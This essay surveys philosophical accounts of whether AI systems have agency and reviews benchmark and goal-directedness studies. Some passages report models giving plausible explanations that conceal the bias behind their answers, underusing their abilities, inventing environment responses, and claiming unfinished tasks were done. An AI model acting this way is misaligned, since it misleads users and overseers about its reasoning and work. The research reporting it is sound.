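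The definition can help judge whether a system is trying to influence people. Researchers had suggested making a recommender system aim for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers build the model from past click data, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change what the system recommends. By their test, the system would be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

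### Profiles of agency

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) complains that the usual definitions don't distinguish one AI system from another. He thinks no AI system meets Davidson's conditions, because none has mental states of its own, while all of them, even a program that follows rules written by experts, meet the minimal conditions proposed by Barandiaran and two co-authors. Longin suggests a scale with these two definitions at its ends and other sets of conditions in between.

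His main candidate for the middle is a minimal theory of mind, the ability to keep track of others' goals and where they last encountered an object, without representing their beliefs as such. This would explain how young children can anticipate that someone will look for a toy in the wrong place. But it is not obvious why understanding others should mark the middle of a scale of agency. A solitary animal might be extremely good at getting what it wants without having any idea what other animals want.

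A single scale also implies that we can always say which of two systems has more agency. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids this by describing systems along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation. Bacteria do this, but pocket calculators don't. At a higher level, it chooses actions by weighing the value of their possible outcomes.
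- Autonomy: the system can start its own behaviour. At a higher level, in a sense that goes beyond Floridi and Sanders', it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer put in.
- Efficacy: the system affects the world without a person in between.
- Planning: the system has learned to do things that are useful only because of what they lead to.
- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. It is enough for this that it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them.

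Dung thinks that planning and intentionality require some intelligence even in their simplest forms, but that the other three dimensions do not. Experiments can help place a system on each dimension. For example, researchers can train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing and see whether the rat presses less. If it does, the food's value was probably guiding it, but if it presses as often as before, it may only have formed a habit.

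On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each scores higher on some dimension, neither has more agency overall. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) also proposes a partial order rather than a single ranking, but its theory is about living things and requires, among other things, that an organism keep regenerating the structures that make it up.

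Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score each of their four dimensions from 0 to 5. By autonomy they mean acting without external direction. Efficacy combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in. A system with an intermediate impact scores 2 in a simulation, 3 if people have to carry out what it suggests, and 4 if it acts on the physical world directly. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to generating new goals without limit, and generality from being unable to do anything to being able to do every kind of intellectual work that people do. They give these scores to four systems:

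| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If we apply Dung's rule to these scores, Claude has more agency than either AlphaGo or ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car has more than AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no overall ranking. For instance, the car acts more independently than Claude and has more effect on its surroundings, but it can only drive. Adding up the scores would not be a sound way to rank these pairs, because nobody has shown that a step in generality is worth the same as a step in autonomy.

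A profile like this is more useful to a regulator than a yes-or-no answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest continuous monitoring for highly autonomous systems, and rules that cover several sectors for highly general ones. But people can disagree about profiles too. Dung says that a language model without additional tools lacks even minimal efficacy, because it only produces text and people must do the rest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because they count its influence on what people think and decide. This disagreement is easy to state, since both sides agree about what ChatGPT-3.5 can do.

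### Where does agency begin?

A profile doesn't show where agency begins. Often this doesn't matter, just as a weather forecaster can report the temperature, wind and rain without deciding when the weather becomes bad. But someone who asks whether AI systems have agency wants to know whether these scores measure agency at all. Cranes differ in strength, reach and precision, but they aren't agents. A sceptic could accept every score in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table and take them to measure how powerful and independent a tool is.

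Both accounts do have a lower limit. Dung says that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever else it can do. A robot that chose all its movements at random might start its own behaviour and affect the world, but without any systematic purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise exclude anything that has no goal or can't influence its environment.

So the objection is wrong as it stands, but it can be repaired. Both limits depend on what it is to have a goal. Dung uses Dennett's test, by which a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. Helpfulness comes in degrees, so we still don't know how helpful the attribution has to be.

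*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a firmer boundary. It divides information processing into three ordered classes and holds that only systems capable of the highest have genuine agency. It also rejects the view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because that would make agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. But being capable of the highest class is only a necessary condition, so the test can rule out agency but can't confirm it. Anyone who draws such a line must also argue that agency begins there, and not just a more complicated kind of processing.

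Profiles also provide no argument against someone who thinks that a machine could not possibly act. Dung assumes that artificial agency is conceptually possible because an account that ruled it out could not describe how AI systems differ in agency. That assumption is sensible for a tool meant to compare systems, but a sceptic will not accept it merely because it is useful.

### Levels of abstraction and goals

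These definitions still require us to state a level of abstraction. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same language model can have a different profile once engineers give it new tools. If we leave the cheese out of our description of the mouse, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will identify the mouse's position as what the mouse wants.

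Even the number of agents in a system can depend on how much detail the description includes. Some reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed description, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, because the actor aims to follow the critic's advice and the critic aims to predict the reward correctly. In a coarser description, they find one agent that aims for reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate.

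They are stricter than Floridi and Sanders about which variables one may use. It must be clear how to measure and change each variable, since otherwise nobody could carry out the experiments. A philosopher who wanted to include intentions in a causal model would therefore have to say what values they may take and also explain how an experimenter could change them.

The biggest difference is over goals. The traffic light that counts cars and favours the busier road can meet Floridi and Sanders' criteria, and so can one that tries out different timings and keeps those that shorten the queues. If roadworks further on meant that longer green lights made the queues worse, the first light would continue as before, but the second would change its timings. According to the causal definition, only the second is an agent.

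Floridi and Sanders could add the causal test as a fourth criterion at any level that includes the effects of what the system does. This need not make groups and organisations harder to study, as they worried a criterion based on goals would, because we can apply the test without first knowing what a system is trying to achieve. For example, a firm that would change its prices if its customers changed easily passes the test.

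## On what positive grounds is AI denied agency?

Several philosophers deny that AI systems are agents for reasons that don't depend on the lack of a definition of agency. They name a condition for agency and argue from how AI systems work that these systems don't meet it. Such an argument fails if agency doesn't require the condition or if AI systems do meet it.

### Giving reasons

Anscombe used the question "Why?" to pick out intentional actions, and a chatbot, unlike a thermostat, can answer it. If you ask why it recommended one hotel over another, it will probably mention the price and the distance from the station. A sceptic who relies on Anscombe's condition therefore has to explain why this answer doesn't count.

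When a language model explains its recommendation, the explanation may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. Timaite and Castelle note that it is trivial to get such explanations after the fact, but that their relation to the earlier output is dubious. They cite a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

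People do much the same. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they gave reasons other than its position. But on many other occasions the reasons people give do guide them, so we don't conclude that these shoppers never act for reasons. Someone who says she is carrying an umbrella because of the forecast will usually leave it at home if the forecast changes. We can test the chatbot in the same way, by raising the price of the hotel it recommended and asking again. If it now recommends the other hotel, the price probably did influence its first recommendation.

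A follower of Anscombe may answer that influence is not enough, because the chatbot doesn't understand the price as a reason for anything. The argument then depends on whether language models understand what they process. Some of the models' explanations are false, but this doesn't settle the question, and engineers may make the explanations more accurate.

### Norms that come from staying alive

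Another group of philosophers begins with living things instead of reasons. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, thought that a loose or metaphorical concept of agency had been useful in the study of the mind, but that researchers now needed a deeper one, partly to help them create artificial agents. On their definition, an agent is a self-maintaining system that adjusts its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to keep itself going. It has to meet three conditions:

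- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its environment by its own activity.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system, and not just its environment, is the source of what passes between them.
- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by norms, so that it can succeed or fail.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, illustrate the conditions with a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism produces the bacterium's parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Because it has to keep doing this to survive, sugar is good for it and a chemical that damages the membrane is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. It also does the swimming itself. A hospital patient isn't acting when a nurse turns him over in bed, even if that is exactly what he needs.

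The account explains fairly well what a thermostat seems to lack. If the room freezes, the people in it suffer, but the thermostat is not harmed.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity. A model does not produce or maintain itself, since people and machines outside it do that. Writing text doesn't affect the model, because its weights stay the same. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text that the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. The model fails the normativity condition because engineers chose the measure of error that training reduced, and a bad answer does the model no harm.

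Barandiaran and Almendros think that the models only partly fail the asymmetry condition. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then produces its reply rather as a ball rolls down a slope. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. With additional memory, tools and instructions to plan and check its work, a model can partly change the conditions that shape its output. They compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to work out what to do next.

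In 2024 such extended systems were unreliable. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine one that is 98% accurate at making a cake and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a recipe has 50 steps and each independently succeeds with probability 0.98, the whole recipe succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999, the whole recipe succeeds about 95% of the time. Later systems are much more reliable, and they often correct mistakes that nobody has pointed out. Barandiaran and Almendros had taken the failure to do this as a sign that models have no norms of their own.

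These improvements weaken the objection about asymmetry, but not the main argument. A system could correct every mistake it made by a standard that other people had given it. (A clumsy cook, on the other hand, is still an agent, so reliability was never the central issue.)

A better reply is to ask why an agent's norms have to come from maintaining itself. Someone on hunger strike acts against her body's needs. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this, because they think people also maintain an identity made up of habits that support one another. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is following norms that come from being a philosopher, not from needing food. Similarly, the hunger striker may be preserving her identity as someone who stands by a cause. But Zeus can't die and needs nothing, yet when he throws a thunderbolt he seems to be acting if anyone is. One could say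 that he too has an identity to preserve, but it is not obvious that his throw counts as an action only for that reason.

So perhaps the condition of normativity specifies what a system needs for things to be good or bad for it, rather than what it needs to act. Animals have both capacities, so it is hard to tell from animals alone whether a system could have one without the other.

Even if the condition is right, it doesn't exclude machines in general. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation they describe "is not restricted to living organisms". In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy, and argues that agency depends on systems far from equilibrium. A bacterium is one such system, and would be dead if it reached equilibrium with its surroundings.

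Suppose engineers built a program that had to earn the money for its own computing and stopped for good if the money ran out. Some outcomes would then be bad for the program in something like the way poison is bad for a bacterium. It shouldn't matter that people set the program up this way, since evolution set up the bacterium, and the norms are supposed to come from what keeps a system going now, whatever its origin. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that a bacterium makes its own parts, while the program would only pay for them. That difference is real, but they would need to explain why agency depends on it.

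### A history of one's own

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Gorka Muñoz-Gil look for a threshold that separates agents from everything else without requiring life or consciousness. Their examples of agents are humans and higher animals. The actions such an agent takes and the goals it forms depend on its environment, the ways it can interact with that environment (its adaptive repertoire), and what it has learned and achieved as an individual (its accessible history). Its actions change all three in turn.

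On this account, an agent must also be able to develop goals beyond those it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to get food by cracking things open with a stone may then try to crack open objects it has never seen the others open. Single-celled organisms don't qualify, because their reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are, not on their individual experience. This rules out the bacterium, which Barandiaran and Almendros treat as a paradigm of agency.

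Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil examine two systems from 2023, one of which is Coscientist. In Coscientist, the language model GPT-4 designs and carries out chemical experiments using web search, a reader for technical documents, a program that runs code, and laboratory equipment. Coscientist has a repertoire but can't add to it. It also has no lasting history, because its memory resets after each experiment.

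The other system, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, is a simulated town called Smallville, in which a language model controls each resident. Each resident starts with a paragraph about its work and relationships. The system records what happens to the resident, retrieves memories relevant to its current situation, and occasionally summarises them in thoughts such as "I like music". When one resident, Isabella Rodriguez, was told to organise a Valentine's party, it invited nine others, three of whom invited more. Those who accepted changed their plans for the day.

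Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these residents genuine agents inside the simulation, although Park and colleagues claim only that the residents are believable, like Disney characters. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil doubt that the design would work as well outside the simulation, because residents sometimes retrieved the wrong memories or made up events. They also find a simulated world too limiting, because its designers fix the effects of every possible action in advance. That objection doesn't show much, since the rules of chess fix the effect of every move too, and chess players still act.

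They concluded that language models were not yet agents, but that a system with tools like Coscientist's, the ability to extend those tools and a memory like Smallville's would deserve to be considered one. They expected this verdict to go out of date quickly, perhaps by the time their paper appeared. Many programs now keep notes between sessions and write new tools for themselves, so we no longer have good reason to deny that they are agents on the grounds that they lack a history or an adaptable repertoire.

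The requirement of new goals is harder to meet. A program that repairs software may decide to write a test, but it does so to carry out its user's request, and it stops writing tests when the repair is finished. If its notes led it to pursue a project nobody had asked for in later sessions, it would be more like the capuchin. Engineers could probably build such a program, although users might not want it.

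One may also doubt that agency requires a history. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of him, which then walks to his house. The copy has learned and achieved nothing. Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts, but many people would say that it acts when it opens the front door. If they are right, a history matters only because it normally leaves a system in the right state, and engineers might be able to produce that state another way.

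### Setting and examining one's own goals

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that present AI systems have neither basic agency, which a bacterium has, nor the autonomous agency of mature human beings. "Autonomous" here means directing one's own life, which is much more than changing state without a stimulus. It requires setting and revising one's own goals, choosing from an adequate range of worthwhile options, and reflecting critically on one's values.

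Formosa and colleagues make a fairly strong case that AI lacks autonomous agency. A chatbot can write "I respect myself", but they think it lacks the self-understanding that real self-respect requires. Its makers imposed its values through training and feedback, and it can't critically revise them. Formosa and colleagues say that in this respect AI systems resemble people shaped by severe oppression.

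The comparison also shows that this is not a reason to deny AI agency altogether, because people who grow up under oppression still cook, argue and make phone calls. Formosa and colleagues take another example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck in a pit can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He isn't directing his own life, but he acts when he drinks. They also count a bear that steals food from campers as an agent, even though bears don't examine their values.

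Their denial that AI has even basic agency therefore needs separate support. They use Floridi and Sanders' three criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, but interpret them more strictly, so that autonomy requires a degree of self-determination. They then argue that AI systems cannot learn from experience as it happens, lack a body that engages with its surroundings, and pursue only the objectives that people programmed. The claim about learning was already too broad, because some systems keep adjusting their rules while in use. It is even less plausible for programs that consult notes on their earlier work.

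As for the claim about objectives, a bacterium didn't choose to aim at survival any more than a chess program chose to aim at checkmate. Formosa and colleagues could reply that survival is good for the bacterium, while winning does nothing for the chess program. That may well be the right reply, but their argument would then depend on the one about norms that come from staying alive.

An AI can't lack agency merely because someone else supplied its goal. A child who tidies her room because her father told her to is still acting. Perhaps she has made the goal her own by deciding to obey, but then a sceptic would have to explain what making a goal one's own involves and why a program that follows an instruction hasn't done it.

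### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that AI systems are more like parts of an agent than like agents. Three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system lies in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle itself determines where to bend so that the food reaches the mouth. He concludes that a tentacle meets all of Floridi and Sanders' criteria for agency, since it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but he thinks it would be wrong to call it an agent.

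His reason is that we can understand what the tentacle does only by looking at the whole animal. Its movement counts as fetching because it brings food to the octopus's mouth. If a detached tentacle moved in the same way, it might be inspecting the food or just twitching. He says the tentacle lacks *functional unity*, which requires a system to both generate and pursue its own goals. The tentacle pursues goals without generating them, while the brain arguably generates goals but needs the rest of the body to pursue them. Only the whole octopus does both. Similarly, he argues, the software in a self-driving car is driving only in relation to a person who has decided where to go.

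Floridi and Sanders could accept that a tentacle is an agent at some levels of abstraction. This is more believable than calling a rock an agent, and some researchers have even suggested that tentacles might be conscious separately from the brain. Figà-Talamanca would reply that if we stretch the concept of agency this far, it loses its original meaning.

However, we often need to look at a larger whole to understand something that is plainly an action. A worker ant that carries food to the nest makes little sense apart from the colony, but ants are a standard example of creatures that act. Figà-Talamanca discusses the similar case of sailors who each do part of the navigation of a ship. He answers that we can describe what each sailor does as intentional even in isolation, which is not true of a compass. But we can also describe a self-driving car as braking to avoid a pedestrian without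 knowing its destination. And a taxi driver is still driving when a passenger chooses the destination.

Figà-Talamanca can answer that the taxi driver has goals of her own, such as earning a living, while AI systems have only the goals of their programmers and users. This is a better argument, but it no longer relies much on the point about tentacles, and we again need to know what makes a goal a system's own.

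Figà-Talamanca suggests part of an answer by citing the biologist Johannes Jaeger, who holds that even the simplest organisms always act to keep themselves going. Figà-Talamanca says that when a self-driving car's software takes it to refuel because it is running low, the software preserves only the car, not itself. But the software would stop working if the car ran out of power, just as a brain would stop working if the body starved. The software may still lack goals of its own, but the reason can't be that it preserves itself only by preserving the car.

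### Does agency depend on how we treat a system?

These arguments all rest on something that AI systems lack. Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to look for agency in a system at all, because something becomes an agent through how others treat it. They draw on the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency as having two main sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame an agent, expect it to give reasons, and recognise that it has rights and duties. Nobody can be accountable alone, so Timaite and Castelle conclude that a model cannot simply *have* agency, or have more of it than an earlier model.

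They suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI system for a failure, hold it answerable for what it did, or give it a present and expect one in return. They think AI systems are not agents to the extent that these questions sound absurd. But the answer can vary with the people involved. Timaite and Castelle say that language models are agents for researchers who treat them as capable of deceiving and scheming. They also say that California granted self-driving cars agency within a limited domain when it permitted them, and revoked that agency when it later withdrew permission.

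This is a plausible account of who counts as answerable to whom, but a less plausible account of acting. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child. On Timaite and Castelle's theory, the sow was presumably an agent for that court, while a sow that did the same thing in a place without animal trials would not have been. Yet most of us would say that both sows acted and neither was to blame.

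The theory also has trouble explaining how anyone becomes an agent. Blaming, praising and licensing are actions. If people can act only because others treat them as agents, then those others must be able to act too, and we have to ask what makes them agents. It is simpler to suppose that people could act before anyone held them accountable.

Barandiaran and Almendros insist on examining a language model's structure and how it works to determine what kind of thing it is, and they reject the idea that a social convention could settle this. They are right if the question is whether the model acts, but Timaite and Castelle's approach is more useful for deciding who should answer for the results. However, one of Timaite and Castelle's reasons for thinking it pointless to blame an AI system is that models stop learning after training. That reason is weaker for a program that records a complaint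 and behaves differently the next day, though this doesn't show that the program deserves the blame.

### Infants, cats and companies

A condition for agency that excludes newborn babies and cats is probably too strict. The table shows how the conditions apply to some agents and possible agents other than AI systems. Several entries are open to dispute.

| Condition | Newborn | Cat | Bacterium | Company |
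|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can give its reasons | no | no | no | yes, through its staff |
| Has norms that come from maintaining itself | yes | yes | yes | arguably |
| Has its own history and forms new goals | barely | yes | no | yes |
| Reflects critically on its values | no | no | no | arguably |
| Generates and pursues its own goals | yes | yes | arguably | arguably |
| Others hold it accountable | no | rarely | no | yes |

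Requiring agents to give reasons, reflect on values and be accountable excludes both newborns and cats. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly object that Danielle Swanepoel's account, which requires agents to act with intent and to have beliefs and desires, rules out most animals. Timaite and Castelle report that John Symons and Syed Abumusab have a similar worry about children. Someone can reasonably reserve the word "agency" for what adults do, but that excludes ants as well as fires, so it doesn't show that a chatbot is more like a fire than like an ant.

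The conditions about self-maintenance and having one's own goals do better. They classify the newborn, the cat and perhaps the bacterium as agents, but not the thermostat, which roughly matches Burge's account of primitive agency.

Companies are a harder case for anyone who uses these conditions to exclude machines. A company has to keep earning money to survive, replaces its own parts by hiring and buying, and can go bankrupt. If it is an agent, then something artificial can be one. A sceptic will say that the company's living employees do the acting. But suppose the company replaced its employees with programs one at a time, and still paid its bills and entered new markets. If it stopped being an agent at some point, living people must have mattered to its agency in their own right, and not only because they kept the company going.

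A condition would also beg the question if someone chose it just to keep machines out. Anscombe was writing about human intentions in 1957. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published their definition long before chatbots like ChatGPT, and wanted it to be useful to people who build artificial agents. Formosa and colleagues took their conditions for autonomous agency from older theories of what it is for a person to govern her own life. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil did have AI in mind, but they designed their conditions so that a machine could meet them. Functional unity is more open to suspicion, because Figà-Talamanca introduces it to explain why neither tentacles nor AI systems are agents, although the idea of self-determination behind it comes from biology.

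Most of these writers limit their denials to existing systems. Formosa and colleagues leave open that future machines could have basic agency without consciousness, and even a limited form of moral agency. Timaite and Castelle expect that talk of AI agency could become coherent if people consistently held such systems accountable or the law required it. So someone who cites these arguments against a new system has to check whether the new system also lacks what the earlier ones lacked.

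## How do the definitions classify thermostats, chatbots and AI agents?

To make the definitions easier to compare, the table below applies all of them to a thermostat, a chess program with fixed rules, a chatbot with fixed weights, an AI agent, a bacterium and an adult human. The AI agent is a program built around a language model. It uses tools such as a web browser, works for hours on one instruction, keeps notes between sessions and can schedule its own next session.

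Floridi and Sanders' criteria need a stated level of abstraction. The one used here includes all the system's inputs and outputs during one session, such as a game, a conversation or a day, but nothing stored from earlier sessions. An observer may watch any number of sessions. The three answers in the Floridi and Sanders column are for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, in that order. P marks a published verdict, and D marks a verdict that follows from applying the definition to the case.

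| System | Three criteria | Causal definition | Intentional stance | Graded profile | Life | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes, no, no (D) | no alone, yes with its designers (P) | disputed (P) | very low (D) | no (D) | no (D) |
| Chess program | yes, arguably, no (D) | no (D) | yes (P) | low (D) | no (D) | no (P) |
| Chatbot | yes, no, no (D) | arguably yes (D) | disputed (P) | middling (P) | no (P) | no, but contested (P) |
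| AI agent | yes, yes, yes (D) | yes, if it passes the tests (D) | probably yes (D) | higher (P) | no (D) | contested (D) |
| Bacterium | yes, yes, doubtful (D) | no alone, yes with its evolution (D) | barely (P) | low (D) | yes (P) | no (P) |
| Adult human | yes, yes, yes (D) | yes (P) | yes (P) | highest (D) | yes (P) | yes (P) |

The chatbot in the table does not qualify as an agent under the three criteria, whereas *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* concludes that large models arguably meet all three and pursue goals as well. These verdicts concern different systems and use different senses of "autonomy". The chatbot in the table has fixed weights and waits for messages. The paper counts a model as autonomous if it produces its output without step-by-step guidance, and as adaptable partly because its makers continue to train it.

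A chatbot counts as adaptable if we observe only the latest message and its reply. But the chess program would also count if we observed only each player's latest move and not the board, because the program responds differently to the same move at different points in the game. Few people would take this as a sign that it learns.

The bacterium's adaptability is doubtful for a similar reason. After a few minutes in a sugary solution, a bacterium responds differently to the same concentration of sugar. But if we include those minutes in our description, one fixed rule may cover everything it does.

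Under the causal definition, an agent is a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. This definition classifies bacteria much as it classifies thermostats. A bacterium that swims towards sugar would presumably keep doing so if sugar became poisonous, so the bacterium alone would not count as an agent. But over many generations, natural selection would favour bacteria that swam elsewhere, so the bacterium together with its evolution would count as one, like the thermostat together with its designers. The causal definition therefore doesn't support the view that bacteria act and thermostats don't.

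The chatbot is harder to classify. Its frozen weights count against calling it an agent, but Kenton and colleagues say that humans are easy to classify because we can tell them in words that their actions will have different effects, and we can tell a chatbot the same thing. Suppose we tell it that someone has swapped the wires of two light switches, and ask which one now works the lamp. A competent chatbot will name the other switch, although its weights haven't changed. Within the conversation, its choice depends on what the choice would bring about, as the definition requires.

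The thermostat's classification under the intentional stance is disputed. Dennett is willing to describe a thermostat as having beliefs and desires, while Wong uses it to illustrate the design stance. On Wong's account, we understand a thermostat once we know what it is for, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. For the chatbot, the dispute is over whether next-word prediction explains its behaviour better than beliefs and desires do.

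The graded profile combines published scores with *Agency in Humans and AI*, which lists seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of them. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room rates similarly low. *Agency in Humans and AI* finds little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent", since both differ from a grain of sand that the current carries along. Current AI agents rate higher because they can form plans and subgoals, but people still set most of their final goals.

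The columns for life and reasons are nearly opposite. The bacterium is alive but has no reasons, while the AI agent isn't alive but can at least state reasons. So no single ranking of these six systems by how agent-like they are would satisfy both groups of philosophers.

### Abstract puzzles and long tasks

Some entries in the table could change as people learn more about AI systems or build better ones. For example, Wong's doubts about ChatGPT, from January 2025, rested partly on test results.

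ChatGPT was already close to passing Turing's test. In an experiment Wong cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. Wong thought researchers remained unconvinced partly because such models did poorly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. In a typical ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Wong argues that in humans and higher animals, general abilities rest on narrower ones, such as reasoning and abstraction. If a system converses well but can't solve simple abstract puzzles, we have less reason to think its conversation comes from the abilities that would make it an agent.

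Leading models now do well on these puzzles. According to *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%, according to the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. The Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the Foundation's standard software and 99.9% using software that relies on OpenAI's features for managing context.

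So we can no longer cite failure at abstract puzzles as a reason to doubt that the leading models are agents. But Wong also hesitated because nobody quite understood how ChatGPT's architecture produced its abilities, and better scores don't explain that. Better scores also don't show that the models act. Wong looked for abstract reasoning because it involves mental agency in humans, but a sceptic can say that a machine reaches the same answers without mental agency.

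GPT-6 Astra's two scores also show how much the result depends on the software around the model. A verdict about agency should therefore apply to the whole system, including its memory and tools, not just the language model.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

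A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and it may finish the others much faster than a person would, so the horizon isn't the length of time it can work reliably. By itself, the horizon is also little evidence of agency. A pocket calculator can instantly do a sum that would take someone all afternoon, and nobody thinks this makes it an agent. Wong raises a similar objection to tests that researchers call agency benchmarks. A person could complete the tasks in these tests, such as planning a trip, only by acting, but it doesn't follow that a program acts when it completes them.

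Success at long tasks is still some evidence that a system pursues goals flexibly, as several of the definitions require, because a system usually can't finish a long task without noticing that something has gone wrong and trying another way. It would be better to test for this flexibility directly.

### Do models try to reach their goals?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate what a model can do from how far it uses its abilities to reach a goal that someone has given it. A weak model may be doing its best, while a strong one may be doing much less than it could. They define goal-directedness as

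GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it uses them fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model can measure the blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

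The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement contains a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. For a block 8 centimetres tall, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres with one measurement and 0.4 with the average of four. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task.

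They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

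Other tasks required planning, and in some of these the program replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, and also when a tower fell down and they could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that a model's goal-directedness is fairly stable across tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

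A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that its makers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which would compete with the goal of measuring carefully. People also cut corners when they have other things to do, and they are still agents. The blocks are a narrow test, and the models tested are now old. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's responses.

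Newer systems can also stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tasks that required a certain number of distinct, valid items, and used a separate program to check the results. Agents sometimes submitted the same item twice or said they had finished when they hadn't. In some settings, agents with standard control software completed none of the tasks, while software that kept a list of the remaining work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. Again, whether a system persists depends partly on the software around the model.

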